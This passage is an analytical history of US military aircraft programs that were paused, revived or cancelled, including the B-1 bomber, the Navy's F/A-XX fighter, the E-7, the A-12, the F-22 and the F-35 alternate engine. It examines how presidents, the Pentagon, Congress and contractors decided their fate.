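A flying prototype was also useful for lobbying. In March 1979 Carter's own Air Force secretary, John Stetson, invited Representative Robert Daniel to fly a mission in a B-1. The next day Daniel told the House that the flight had strengthened his belief that cancelling the bomber was a mistake, according to the Congressional Record's *Cancellation of B-1 Bomber Production Viewed as a Mistake* (1979).

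Carter's preference for cruise missiles gave the B-1 another chance. The Pentagon began studying which aircraft should replace the B-52 as the missiles' carrier. The Air Force first favored a wide-bodied transport but switched to a modified B-1 in September 1979, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Congress and the Manned Penetrating Bomber Debate* (1980), a paper that argued for reviving the bomber. Rockwell was promoting a simpler, fixed-wing missile carrier based on the B-1.

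Although the administration opposed building the B-1, the Pentagon initially requested $30.3 million for fiscal 1981 to test the missile-carrier idea on the third prototype. It also requested $30.7 million for other tests, including tests of the bomber's resistance to nuclear effects. Together the two requests came to about 4 percent of what Congress had provided for the B-1 in fiscal 1977.

### Reagan orders 100 bombers

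By early 1980 the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and Iran was holding American hostages. Many legislators wanted a new bomber but disagreed about which one. The House Armed Services Committee proposed $600 million for Rockwell's missile carrier, and an amendment to cut a third of it failed, 119 to 297. Representative Robert Dornan, later one of the Osprey's defenders, tried to switch procurement money to the original B-1. He withdrew the proposal after colleagues warned that Carter might veto the whole defense bill.

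The Senate Armed Services Committee preferred to enlarge the FB-111, a smaller bomber already in service, and to give it the engine General Electric had developed for the B-1. Senator John Glenn persuaded the Senate to let the Pentagon study several aircraft instead. Senator John Tower, who wanted a bomber soon, called Glenn's amendment a sham that would produce another year of study, but he secured a 1987 deadline for putting the new bomber into service.

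The final compromise authorized $375 million for fiscal 1981. The law required the Pentagon to choose a bomber by March 15, 1981, and listed the B-1, a B-1 variant, the FB-111 and a radar-evading "stealth" aircraft among the candidates. Heritage considered the Senate's vote for further study a victory for Carter, since he did not have to build anything. But the vote also delayed the choice until after the election, and the 1987 deadline favored an aircraft that was already flying.

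The stealth aircraft, which became the B-2, was secret until the summer of 1980, when officials leaked its existence and the Pentagon confirmed it. Democrats then had a bomber of their own to support. Reagan attacked Carter for canceling the B-1 and won the election in November.

Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was not sure the B-1 was worth its price if the stealth bomber would soon replace it. The Air Force estimated that 100 aircraft would cost about $20 billion, while estimates from GAO and the White House budget office ran as high as $40 billion. When Weinberger seemed ready to reject the B-1, the Air Force pressed Rockwell to commit to $20.5 billion. Rockwell agreed, and Reagan decided in July 1981 to buy the bomber. The Pentagon then kept the official price down partly by removing spare parts and support equipment from the program and buying them separately.

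The October announcement covered 100 of the new version, which the Air Force called the B-1B, and 132 stealth bombers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Tale of Two Bombers* (2006). Congress approved the money in December on condition that the B-1B enter service by 1987 and stay within the $20.5 billion cap. The Air Force gave the work to the original contractors without a competition because one would have taken too long.

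The first B-1B flew in October 1984, and the Air Force declared the bomber operational on October 1, 1986. Rockwell delivered the hundredth in May 1988. The program roughly kept to its schedule and budget, but the aircraft fell short of its promised performance, and the defensive electronics were among the chief problems. Bodilly put the cost of fixing the aircraft at $1.9 billion and blamed the rigid schedule and spending cap, which left managers no way to handle technical problems except to accept a less capable aircraft.

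### Why the B-1 came back

Kotz counted 5,200 companies in 48 states with B-1 contracts. This network helps explain why the House came within three votes of keeping production money in September 1977, but not why the bomber returned, because the suppliers were already in place when Carter canceled it. Political scientists have used Senate votes on the B-1 to measure how much contracts mattered.

The Air Force had also always wanted a new bomber, though how hard it fought for the B-1 varied. In 1976 its chief of staff, General David Jones, told Congress that the B-1 was "our number one priority" for procurement. A year later he accepted Carter's decision to cancel it. Adams argues that the Air Force cared more about its new F-15 and F-16 fighters, and he recalls Air Force lobbyists outside the House chamber urging members to end B-1 production. In early 1980 the head of the Strategic Air Command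 preferred the FB-111, and the Air Force secretary wanted to spend the money on missiles instead. The generals united behind the B-1 and the stealth bomber only after Reagan's election. Before then, they helped keep the B-1 alive mainly by continuing to ask for a bomber, which gave the test flights and studies a purpose.

Fear of Soviet strength influenced the debate more in 1980 than in 1977. Jones had warned in 1976 that the United States would slide into strategic inferiority without the B-1. This argument about falling behind a rival, which also appears in debates over AI and China, did not save the bomber in 1977, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan it helped persuade Congress to require a new bomber quickly. It was less convincing as a case for the B-1 in particular, because improving Soviet defenses would shorten the aircraft's useful life. Brown thought the case for the B-1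 was much weaker in 1981 than in 1977, when he had considered it a close call.

The B-1 probably could not have returned without a change of president. Dornan's retreat shows that even a House eager for a bomber would not fight Carter over the B-1. But Reagan's election did not guarantee its return, because Weinberger spent months looking for reasons to choose something else. Reagan had promised a stronger defense and needed a bomber soon, and Rockwell had one that could meet the deadline. The election largely explains when the program returned, and the continued research helps explain why the Air Force got a B-1 instead of another aircraft.

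### If Carter had also stopped the research

If Carter had grounded the prototypes, left the fourth unfinished and ended the design contracts, Reagan would still have had drawings, seven years of earlier work and perhaps some stored aircraft, but not the later test results or engineers who had been working on the bomber the month before. Just three months after production stopped, the Pentagon was already warning that some work might have to go elsewhere if Rockwell could not reassemble its team.

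Restarting the B-1 after a complete stop would have taken longer. The Strategic Air Command already expected an enlarged FB-111 to enter service about a year before a revived B-1. Further delay would have strengthened the case for the FB-111, or for waiting for the stealth bomber, as Weinberger was initially inclined to do. A B-1 would still have been possible, but Rockwell would have found it harder to promise 100 aircraft by a fixed date at a fixed price.

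Preserving the research also cost much less than building the bombers. In 1980 the Strategic Air Command estimated that a revived B-1 program would cost $12.5 billion, including only $1.2 billion for further development. The government had already paid for much of the development, and continued testing kept that work usable. Even if supporters lost the vote on production, much smaller sums for flights and studies could keep the program close to a restart until the country had a president who wanted the bomber.

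The production workforce was easier to replace. Contractors dismissed thousands of workers in 1977, but Rockwell still delivered its bombers on schedule in the 1980s. The cancellation left intact a tested design, working prototypes and a group of companies that knew how to develop them.

Carter's decision nevertheless held for four years, during which the government did not pay for a production line. The total savings are harder to estimate. Time expected refitting B-52s for cruise missiles to absorb much of them, and Reagan's 100 B-1s cost about $205 million each in 1981 dollars, twice the 1977 price before adjusting for inflation. But the Air Force bought 144 fewer B-1s than it had planned, and the version it bought was harder to detect because its radar signature was one-tenth the size of the original's.

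## The F/A-XX carrier fighter

In June 2025 the Pentagon proposed finishing the design of the F/A-XX, the Navy's next carrier fighter, but putting off building the aircraft. This was milder than Cheney's attempt to end the Osprey or Carter's decision to stop production of the B-1. Congress rejected the proposal, and on September 29, 2026 the Navy awarded Boeing a development contract worth more than $20 billion.

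The Navy plans to start replacing its F/A-18E/F Super Hornets, and the Growlers that jam enemy radar, with the F/A-XX in the 2030s. It wants a stealthier, longer-range aircraft whose pilot can also direct drones. Officials call this a sixth-generation fighter, one generation after the F-35. In March 2025, President Trump chose Boeing to build the Air Force's own sixth-generation fighter, the F-47. At the time, Boeing was also competing with Northrop Grumman for the Navy's aircraft.

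### The Pentagon asks for $74 million

The Navy had planned to choose a builder for the F/A-XX that same month, and Congress provided $453.8 million for fiscal 2025 on that assumption, but the Navy made no award. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Navy had already delayed about $1 billion for the program because of spending caps in a 2023 law. In early June, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon wanted to move $500 million from the F/A-XX to the F-47, according to TWZ's *Pentagon "All In" On Air Force's F-47, Puts Navy's F/A-XX On Ice*.

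Later that month, the Pentagon requested $74 million for the F/A-XX in fiscal 2026, 84 percent less than the year before. It requested about $3.5 billion for the F-47. In the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*, one official told reporters that industry could move quickly on only one such fighter for now, and that the president's priority was the F-47. Another said that a minimal budget would avoid overcommitting the country's qualified engineers and would let the Navy build on work done for the F-47. The $74 million would complete the design and keep the option of building the fighter later.

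At the same briefing, the Pentagon cited the needs of industry as a reason to keep older fighters in production. It requested 21 F-15EXs partly to preserve industrial capacity, and it cut F-35 purchases from 74 to 47 while staying at the minimum production rate. These positions are compatible because a production line loses its workers when orders stop, while a new development program has to find engineers who may already be busy elsewhere.

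The White House repeated the argument on July 15 in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2025), warning that awarding the F/A-XX contract would probably delay the "higher-priority" F-47 and was unlikely to get the Navy its fighter any sooner. The argument depended on how scarce the engineers were, but the statement gave no figures. According to Everstine's *White House*, industry maintained that it had the capacity for both fighters. Boeing, which openly disputed the Pentagon's view, knew its own workforce better than the Pentagon did but also stood to win a second fighter contract.

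### The Navy and the appropriators object

Officially, the Navy went along with the freeze. But it reportedly listed $1.4 billion for the F/A-XX among its "unfunded priorities", the list each service sends Congress every year of what it would buy with more money. The Senate Appropriations Committee then proposed adding exactly that amount, according to Trevithick's *F/A-XX Naval Fighter Rescued From Purgatory In New Defense Spending Bill* (2026).

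The admirals also made their case in public. Vice Admiral Daniel Cheever, who commands the Navy's air forces, said in August that he was "eagerly awaiting" the fighter. At a forum in December, the Navy's top officer, Admiral Daryl Caudle, told reporters that his job was "to pressurize that decision". He acknowledged that the Navy had to buy the aircraft at a reasonable cost and without damaging its other programs. At the same forum, Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said there was a commitment to deliver the fighter but that officials were still working out whether industry could support it.

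The House Appropriations Committee had objected before the White House issued its statement. In a June 2025 report, the committee complained that the Navy was investing too little in fighters while China was "rapidly out-producing" the United States in advanced ones. Its bill included $972 million for the F/A-XX, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

The armed services committees, which authorize programs but do not fund them, eventually accepted the Pentagon's figure. The House committee announced that the defense policy act contained "full funding" for the F/A-XX, but this meant the $74 million the Pentagon had requested.

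| Step in the fiscal 2026 budget | Amount for the F/A-XX |
|---|---|
| Pentagon request, June 2025 | $74 million |
| House Appropriations Committee bill | $972 million |
| Senate Appropriations Committee proposal | $1.4 billion above the request |
| Defense policy act, signed December 18, 2025 | $74 million authorized |
| Final spending act, signed February 3, 2026 | $971.6 million, or $897.3 million above the request |

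Todd Harrison, a defense budget expert at the American Enterprise Institute, told Defense One that such splits are not uncommon and that appropriators "have the ultimate say" (*Navy's future fighter jet program revived in new funding bills*, 2026).

The armed services committees may have supported the fighter more than their $74 million suggests. The 2025 tax and spending law set aside another $750 million for the F/A-XX, according to the Reuters report *US Navy's next-generation fighter decision to be unveiled soon, sources say* (Stone, 2026). Those committees had worked on the law's defense provisions. The same report put the fiscal 2026 addition at $1.4 billion, but that was the Senate committee's proposal, not the final amount.

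### Money with instructions

Cheney's Pentagon had withheld the Osprey's money. In 2025, the Pentagon instead used nearly all of the F/A-XX's funds for that fiscal year to extend existing contracts, and the appropriators complained that this had "minimal demonstrated value to the program". The extensions let the Pentagon put off choosing a builder without openly impounding the money.

The appropriators tried to prevent a repeat and get the fighter into service sooner. Their explanatory statement, published in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, directed the secretary of defense to use the new money and any left from earlier years to award a single company the contract for engineering and manufacturing development. In this phase, the company turns a design into test aircraft and prepares for production.

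Explanatory statements are not legally binding, so the appropriators also put restrictions in the bill. The bill required the secretary to spend the money on the development contract and barred the Pentagon from using funds from that year or any earlier one to "pause, cancel, or terminate" the program, so an administration that disliked the fighter could no longer use public money to keep the contractors waiting.

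Congress gave the Navy secretary 45 days to report on the schedule for awarding the contract, the plan for spending the money and whatever had kept the Navy from using earlier funds, but it did not set a date for choosing the builder. Counting from the signing, the report was due around March 20.

The fighter money was in a package of five regular spending bills that the House passed on January 22 and the Senate on January 30, according to Legilist's *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026). Trump could not have vetoed the F/A-XX provisions without also rejecting the rest of the $838.7 billion defense budget and four other bills. Support for the fighter is also hard to measure, because members who voted for the package were voting for everything else in it too.

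### Boeing wins

Trevithick (2026) reported in *Boeing Wins F/A-XX Next Generation Navy Stealth Fighter Contract* that the Navy missed its own August deadline for the award. On September 9, Reuters reported, citing two people briefed on the matter, that the Pentagon had chosen a company. It also reported that some Pentagon officials had wanted to delay the program by up to three years.

On September 16, General Dale White, a top Pentagon procurement official, was still concerned about industry developing both fighters at once (Altman and Rogoway, 2026, *Industrial Base Concerns Over Building F/A-XX And F-47 Remain*). He added that the problem was not unique to fighters.

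The Navy announced the award 13 days later. *US Navy selects Boeing to build next-generation F/A-XX fighter* (Simkins, 2026) reported that the contract covers full-scale development and several test aircraft. The Navy therefore has yet to commit to buying a fleet. The fiscal 2026 funds were probably not about to expire, even though the announcement came a day before the fiscal year ended, because Congress normally makes research money available for two years.

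In December, Duffey was still weighing whether industry could cope. In the Pentagon's release, *Department of War and U.S. Navy Award Boeing Contract for F/A-XX* (2026), he called the fighter a "crucial, non-negotiable investment". The acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, called it a "generational leap". Neither man addressed the shortage of engineers in his statement.

Boeing will now build two of the three sixth-generation aircraft that the American military is developing (Losey, 2026, *F-47 Maker Boeing Tapped for Navy's F/A-XX Sixth-Gen Fighter*). The third is Northrop's B-21 bomber. Giving both fighters to one company could help with a shortage of engineers if Boeing reuses much of its F-47 work, as the Pentagon hoped in 2025. If the two aircraft have less in common, Boeing's engineers will have two demanding jobs at once.

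### Does a pause destroy skills?

Supporters of a threatened weapon often warn that if work pauses, the country will lose the ability to build it. Much of what a design team knows is not written down. When the work stops, the engineers take other jobs, and a company that restarts the project must hire new people, who have to relearn that knowledge, sometimes by repeating old mistakes. The danger is greater for aircraft the country rarely designs. In 2025 Rear Admiral Michael Donnelly, then the Navy's director of air warfare, said the F/A-XX could be the Navy's last crewed fighter. If he is right, a design team that breaks up may never have another crewed Navy fighter to work on.

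Trump's first administration used this argument in 2019, when the House Armed Services Committee wanted to cut $500 million from the $1 billion requested for the Air Force's next fighter, the program that led to the F-47. The White House said full funding was "essential to maintaining a strong United States industrial base" and that the cut would set development back three years, according to Defense Daily. In 2025 Trump's second administration argued that industry would suffer if the government started another fighter too soon.

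The White House could have been right both in 2019, when it warned that industry would have too little advanced design work, and in 2025, when it warned of too much at once. When there is plenty of other work, engineers on a paused aircraft move to another and keep practicing. They may forget details of the first design, but the country keeps most of their general skill. A pause across the whole industry would do more damage, since the engineers would have no similar project to join.

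The F/A-XX delay was a weak test of the warning. The 2025 contract extensions probably kept at least part of both companies' teams at work, and the Pentagon wanted to finish the design even under its own plan. The B-1 had come closer to a real stop, and within three months the Pentagon was worried about whether Rockwell could reassemble its team. Awarding the Navy contract may lead to a greater loss of skills than the delay did, because Northrop still has the B-21 but no longer has a Navy fighter to develop.

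### The E-7 radar aircraft

The Pentagon also moved to cancel the E-7 Wedgetail, an airborne radar station that detects distant aircraft and helps commanders direct a battle, in June 2025. Officials said it was badly delayed, had risen in price from $588 million to $724 million per aircraft, and might not survive against a strong enemy. They preferred satellites and more E-2Ds, a smaller radar plane. Congress added $900 million for the E-7 in the same spending act that funded the F/A-XX, and again banned pausing, canceling or terminating the program. By June 2026 the White House was itself trying to shift $1.5 billion to the aircraft, according to *House, mostly, backs $1.5B White House moves to fund E-7 Wedgetail* (Novelly, 2026). The House mostly agreed, approving a transfer of classified Air Force funds but blocking one that would have taken money from the Navy. The $1.5 billion was well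 above what Congress had added, which suggests that the White House had changed its mind and was not just obeying the ban.

### What ended the pause

The appropriators probably did the most to keep the fighter alive. They provided money the Pentagon had not requested and blocked the method it had used to delay the program. The armed services committees' policy act would have left the fighter with $74 million, far too little to begin full-scale development, though the $750 million from the tax law might have paid for a start. The E-7 is further evidence of the appropriators' role. Congress protected it in the same way, even though its builder was not in dispute and the Pentagon objected to it for different reasons.

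Still, Congress may have had more influence over when the Navy got its fighter than over whether it got one. The Pentagon had always kept the option open, and Duffey spoke of a commitment to the aircraft a month before the appropriators released their final bill. The award came about 18 months later than the Navy had first planned, which was half the three-year delay that some officials had reportedly sought. It is also unclear what persuaded the Pentagon to act in September. The ban was almost eight months old by then, and White's remarks suggest that officials still had doubts about industry.

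The Navy's support also mattered, mainly because it gave the appropriators a military case for the fighter and apparently a dollar figure. But it was not enough alone. The Navy had wanted the fighter all along, and the administration still requested only $74 million. Like General Gray with the Osprey, the admirals formally accepted the president's budget while making clear to Congress what they wanted.

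The contractors' influence is harder to judge. Boeing's public rebuttal helped supporters answer the claim that engineers were scarce, but little public evidence of lobbying compares with Rockwell's tally sheets for the B-1. The competition may have weakened the usual appeal to local jobs, because legislators could not be sure until September 2026 whose factories would get the work. Fear of losing design skills seems to have mattered less, since the appropriators' explanatory statement justified the fighter by its range, speed and stealth.

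Both sides of the dispute over the F/A-XX cited China. The House appropriators gave Chinese fighter production as a reason to hurry, and a U.S. official told Reuters that further delay could leave the Navy without a modern carrier fighter in the 2030s. But the Pentagon had presented the budget that froze the F/A-XX as preparation for "the China fight." Rivalry with China made it easy to argue for a new fighter, but the Pentagon could answer that the F-47 should come first.

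## Three aircraft projects that were stopped

Dick Cheney tried for more than three years to end the Osprey and failed. In January 1991, while he was withholding the Osprey's funding, he refused to rescue the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for the Navy's carriers, and the Navy canceled it. In 2009 the Senate refused to buy more F-22 fighters, and in 2011 Congress stopped paying for a second engine for the F-35 fighter. The A-12, the F-22 and the second F-35 engine all had large companies behind them and supporters in Congress.

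| Project | Money | Jobs and states | Decisive step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-12 | Just under $3 billion spent | Main contractors in Missouri and Texas | Navy terminated the contract, January 7, 1991 |
| F-22 | $65 billion for 187 aircraft | Up to 95,000 jobs; work in 44 states | Senate vote of 58–40, July 21, 2009 |
| F-35 second engine | About $2.5 billion through fiscal 2009 | About 800 to more than 1,000 jobs in Ohio; more work in Indiana | House vote of 233–198, February 16, 2011 |

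### The A-12 attack aircraft

The Navy began the A-12 in 1984 to replace the A-6 Intruder, its bomber for night and bad weather. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991), the Navy planned to buy 858 and the Air Force planned to buy its own version. In January 1988 a team of McDonnell Douglas, in St. Louis, and General Dynamics, in Fort Worth, won the development contract. Richard Gephardt, who represented part of St. Louis, became House majority leader in 1989, so the aircraft had a potential advocate in the House leadership.

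The companies agreed to build eight test aircraft for a target price of $4.38 billion, with the first flight due in June 1990. They would share extra costs with the Navy up to a ceiling of $4.78 billion and pay everything above it themselves. The ceiling was supposed to protect the taxpayer, but a large enough overrun could leave the companies unable to finish the aircraft.

The Pentagon ran the A-12 as a "special access" program, with strict controls on every document. Secrecy probably made it harder for outsiders to notice trouble, but a Navy inquiry in November 1990 put most of the blame on people, concluding that existing oversight procedures could have revealed the problems if officials had used them properly. In August 1989, for example, the Pentagon comptroller's staff had raised cost overruns and delays, but a review of major aircraft that winter relied on the Navy's assurances that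 the program was on track.

After that review, Cheney cut the Navy's planned purchase to 620 aircraft but kept the program. He told Congress in April 1990 that the A-12 would fly by early 1991 and that its development would stay within the contract. On May 31 the Navy ordered the first six production aircraft for $1.2 billion. The next day the companies told the Navy that the first flight would be delayed again, the aircraft would miss some performance requirements, and the overrun was more than they could absorb.

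The Navy imposed a new schedule that summer, partly to preserve its right to end the contract later. To save the aircraft, the government would have had to rewrite the contract and pay more. Cheney refused to "ask Congress for more money and bail the contractors out". On January 7, 1991, the Navy terminated the contract for default, meaning the companies had failed to do what they promised.

The A-12's supporters were in a much weaker position than the Osprey's. Bell and Boeing were ready to continue work on the Osprey if the Pentagon released money that Congress had already provided. The A-12's contractors had said they could not deliver under their existing contract, so legislators would have had to defend a rescue of two large companies. Unlike the B-1's supporters, they also had no flying prototype to show their colleagues. The Navy did not support the A-12 as the Marines supported the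 Osprey. Its own inquiry had recommended action against three of its officials, and its contracting officers ended the program.

The Navy also had other uses for the money. The Federation of American Scientists' *A-12 Avenger II* cites an estimate that the A-12 would have taken up to 70 percent of the Navy's aircraft budget within three years. GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1991) reported in March that Congress had appropriated about $6.7 billion for the aircraft and that the Navy had spent just under $3 billion of it. More than half the money was therefore still available to save or spend elsewhere.

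### Twenty-three years of litigation

The Navy had paid the two companies $2.69 billion but had accepted only $1.33 billion worth of work, mostly the products of design reviews. It demanded the other $1.35 billion back. The demand depended on the finding of default, because when the government ends a contract for its own convenience, it generally has to pay for the work done, finished or not. In *A-12 Default Termination Issues* (1991), GAO warned Congress that the government's liability would increase substantially if the termination turned out to be for convenience. The Pentagon meanwhile let the companies postpone repayment, and GAO said it had not received information supporting that decision.

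The companies sued, arguing that Cheney had effectively made the decision and that the Navy's contracting officer had only carried it out. The question was sensitive enough that the Pentagon's inspector general corrected his own report. He had originally written that Cheney decided to terminate the contract, but he changed this to say that Cheney had only refused a bailout and that the Navy had terminated the contract. A trial judge awarded the companies about $1.2 billion in the 1990s, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in 1999.

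The companies said the government had withheld knowledge of stealth technology that they needed to build the aircraft. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that if courts could not judge this defense without exposing military secrets, neither side could collect. The companies would keep the $1.35 billion, and the government would not owe them the $1.2 billion. The Court sent a remaining question back to the lower courts, and in 2014 the contractors settled for a reduced sum, according to National Security Journal. Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas, and General Dynamics provided about $400 million in aircraft and shipbuilding credits, less than a third of what the Navy had originally demanded, even before interest.

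In January 1991 the Navy expected to get money back, so the prospect of termination costs did not protect the A-12. If the companies had been performing well, Cheney would have had to end the contract for convenience, and their supporters could have pointed to a large bill for canceling. The long lawsuit changed how much the government recovered but did not revive the aircraft.

### The F-22 and the Air Force's new leaders

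The Air Force designed the F-22 in the 1980s to defeat Soviet fighters and originally planned to buy about 750. In December 2004 the Pentagon settled on 183, and later added four. Supporters complained that the figure came from a budget exercise rather than a study of how many fighters the country needed. Robert Gates, who became defense secretary under George W. Bush and stayed on under Barack Obama, wanted to stop at 187.

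In June 2008 Gates forced out the Air Force secretary, Michael Wynne, and its chief of staff, General T. Michael Moseley. Wynne was the official who had earlier held back Osprey production. Gates's stated reason was the service's careless handling of nuclear weapons and their parts, including a mistaken shipment of missile components to Taiwan. But both men had also pressed for more F-22s than he wanted. Whether or not the F-22 influenced his decision, the removals let him recommend successors who would accept a smaller fleet.

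The new leaders, Michael Donley and General Norton Schwartz, did accept it. Schwartz told a House committee in May 2009 that 243 was the right number of F-22s but that the Air Force could not afford them. He and Donley then wrote to the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee that they "did not and do not recommend" buying more in the fiscal 2010 budget. They preferred to spend the money on the F-35.

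Other officers objected. General John Corley, who ran the Air Force's combat command, wrote that a fleet of 187 would put the national military strategy at high risk and that about 250 would reduce the risk to moderate. The director of the Air National Guard wanted F-22s to defend the country against cruise missiles. According to the Congressional Record, Senator Daniel Inouye, who chaired the Appropriations Committee and whose state of Hawaii had no F-22 jobs, compared these officers to the Marines who had stood by the Osprey. But General Gray had led the Marine Corps, whereas Corley and the Guard's director were contradicting the heads of their own service. Senators on both sides could therefore cite military judgment.

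### Obama's veto threat

The Senate Armed Services Committee nevertheless added $1.75 billion for seven more F-22s to its fiscal 2010 defense policy bill. Its chairman, the Democrat Carl Levin, and its senior Republican, John McCain, proposed an amendment to remove the money. Congressional support for the F-22 was at first unexpectedly strong, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch*.

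Obama promised to veto the entire $680 billion bill over the seven aircraft, which made up about a quarter of 1 percent of its cost. Gates repeated the threat in a speech in Chicago five days before the vote, calling it a red line, and he and the vice president personally lobbied senators. Senator Saxby Chambliss of Georgia, who led the aircraft's defenders, said he had never seen the White House lobby so hard in almost 15 years in Congress.

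Obama's veto threat was believable. He had singled out the F-22 publicly, so backing down would have been embarrassing. McCain, who had run against him for president the year before, sided with him. The aircraft's supporters would have needed two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto, and the committee's leaders opposed them. A senator who only mildly wanted the aircraft therefore had to consider whether it was worth losing the whole bill and starting again.

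The committee had also taken the $1.75 billion from other military accounts, including $400 million from personnel and $350 million from Army operations. The Levin-McCain amendment put the money back, so its supporters could present the vote as a choice between buying seven F-22s and funding the troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the F-22 had flown no missions.

The two sides disagreed even about the aircraft's price. Chambliss cited $140 million each, the price under the existing contract. McCain quoted an article that put it at $350 million, roughly the whole $65 billion program cost divided by 187 aircraft. Levin divided the new money by the seven aircraft it would buy and got $250 million. His figure was the most useful for the decision because it left out sunk costs.

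The F-22's supporters also invoked foreign rivals, pointing to the stealth fighters that China and Russia were developing. Gates and Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, answered that by 2020 the United States would have almost 1,000 F-22s and F-35s and China would have no comparable fighters. The forecast was wrong about China, whose J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017. But because it came from the country's highest-ranking officer and a defense secretary with a hawkish reputation, senators in 2009 had difficulty arguing that stopping at 187 F-22s would give China the lead.

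### The F-35 as replacement work

Companies in 44 states built the F-22 or its parts, according to PBS's *Senate vote against F-22 funds a win for Obama*. Senator Christopher Dodd of Connecticut, where Pratt & Whitney built the engines, told the Senate that at least 25,000 direct jobs were at stake, or 95,000 counting indirect ones. The claim should have been persuasive because the country was in a deep recession.

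The F-35 weakened resistance to ending the F-22. Lockheed Martin was the main builder of both fighters, and Pratt & Whitney made the engines for both. The Pentagon planned to buy about 500 F-35s over the next five years and more than 2,400 in all, far more than the number of F-22s anyone hoped to buy. Senator Ted Kaufman of Delaware argued that the F-35 would probably create as many jobs as ending the F-22 would eliminate.

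Dodd replied that the new work would come too late. Pratt & Whitney would build 67 fighter engines in 2010 but only 43 in 2011 and 41 in 2012, he said, and skilled workers would not wait for production to pick up. Levin answered with the Pentagon's plan to fund 30 F-35s that year, 70 the next and 109 the year after. The two sets of numbers were reasonably consistent, because an engine is built about two years after the Pentagon pays for it. Workers probably faced a dip of a couple of years, then more work than before. For a company like Lockheed, a dip was much easier to accept than a permanent loss, and its executives also had a reason not to offend the customer for 2,400 aircraft.

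On July 21 the Senate voted 58 to 40 to remove the money for more F-22s. Fifteen Republicans voted for the cut, and 14 Democrats and one independent voted against it. Every senator from Georgia, Connecticut and Washington, where companies did some of the most important F-22 work, voted to keep buying the aircraft. But the 44 states with F-22 work had 88 senators, and the aircraft's defenders won only 40 votes. Many of the other senators apparently had too little F-22 work in their states to justify a fight with the president.

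The vote left the matter unsettled because the House had already passed a defense policy bill with F-22 money, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Senate Drops F-22 Funding, But Fat Lady Hasn't Sung* pointed out. The House gave way at the end of July and removed F-22 money from its defense spending bill. Production ended at 187 aircraft.

### The F-35's second engine

In fiscal 1996 Congress told the Pentagon to develop an alternative to the F135, Pratt & Whitney's engine for the F-35. Legislators remembered the "Great Engine War" of the 1980s, when the Air Force made General Electric and Pratt & Whitney compete each year to supply engines for the F-16. Most studies found that the competition had made the companies more responsive, and some found that it saved money. General Electric and Rolls-Royce built the alternative, the F136, but Congress later stopped paying for it.

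The Pentagon included the second engine, the F136, in its own budgets until fiscal 2006. It then decided that the first engine was developing well enough and tried to end the F136 in each of the next four years by leaving it out of its budget requests. Congress restored the money every time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program*. In 2008 Congress also passed a law requiring the secretary of defense to keep spending on two engines, but the Pentagon still left the F136 out of its requests.

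The disagreement was partly about whether a second engine would save money. Finishing it would cost billions of dollars, which the government would recover only if competition lowered later prices enough. Three studies in 2007 used the same data but reached different estimates of the savings needed. GAO calculated that 10 to 12 percent on engine purchases would be enough. The Pentagon's cost analysts put the figure at about 26 percent, and the Institute for Defense Analyses at 40 percent, or 18 percent if the companies also competed for maintenance work. The institute found that past competitions had saved an average of 14.6 percent, which would be enough by GAO's estimate but not by the other two. All three groups also expected benefits besides money, such as a lower risk that one faulty part would ground every F-35.

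Congress's yearly funding gradually improved the case for finishing the engine. By February 2010 the Pentagon had concluded that buying two engines would cost about as much over the life of the aircraft as buying one, partly because companies had done more of the development work. But the second engine still needed $2.9 billion over several years, and Gates did not think the uncertain savings justified that expense.

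No branch of the armed forces was asking for the F136. Schwartz said he did not want it if it meant fewer F-35s. The Navy's top officer said carriers had no room for two sets of parts. Another senior general said he could buy 100 more Predator drones for the same money. The engine still survived for several years, although the Osprey's history might have suggested that a program could not do so without a service sponsor. Its supporters instead had a respectable argument for competition and a fairly small annual request, such as the $340 million that Congress added for fiscal 2007.

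### Two engine makers and a new House

Most weapons have suppliers who want the money, and no company benefits directly from stopping them. The F136, the second engine for the F-35, was different because cancelling it would give Pratt & Whitney the whole F-35 engine market. Pratt & Whitney had large plants in Connecticut, Florida and Maine, and legislators from those states led the campaign against the F136. *House votes to kill F-35 second engine* (2011) reported that members from Ohio and Indiana, where General Electric and Rolls-Royce would build the engine, unanimously supported it, and that region mattered more than party.

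In May 2010 the House defeated an attempt to remove the engine's funding, 193 to 231. Republicans won control that November, and John Boehner of Ohio became speaker. *House Votes to End Alternate Jet Engine Program* (2011) put the engine's jobs in his state at more than 1,000, while The Fiscal Times' *House Kills F-35 Jet Engine Backed by Boehner* (2011) counted about 800 at the General Electric plant next to his district. On February 16, 2011, the House voted 233 to 198 for an amendment by Tom Rooney, a Florida Republican, to remove $450 million for the engine, even though Boehner's speakership should have made it safer.

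Both sides had lobbied the new members hard, according to Government Executive's *House votes to cut alternate F-35 engine backed by speaker* (2011). Many of the newcomers had campaigned on cutting federal spending, and Rooney presented his amendment as an immediate way to do it. Combining the published counts gives this breakdown:

| Group | For removing the money | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 123 | 68 |
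| Republicans first elected in 2010 | 47 | 40 |
| Other Republicans | 63 | 90 |

The new Republicans were almost evenly split on cutting the engine. They were more willing to cut it than their senior colleagues, but the amendment would still have passed, by roughly 222 to 209, if they had voted in the same proportions as other Republicans. Democrats supplied more than half the votes for it. Citizens Against Government Waste, which campaigned against the engine, counted 39 more Republican votes for the cut in 2011 than in 2010. That implies about 122 Democratic votes in 2010, almost the same as in 2011, although the party had lost about 60 seats in the 2010 election. The share of Democrats who favored the cut therefore rose from about half to nearly two-thirds. The election reduced support for the engine both by bringing in Republicans who wanted to cut spending and by removing Democrats who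 had protected it.

Speaker Boehner's support mattered less than it seemed. By tradition he did not vote, and he could not win the votes of his party's new members, who were trying that day to prove that they would cut even military spending.

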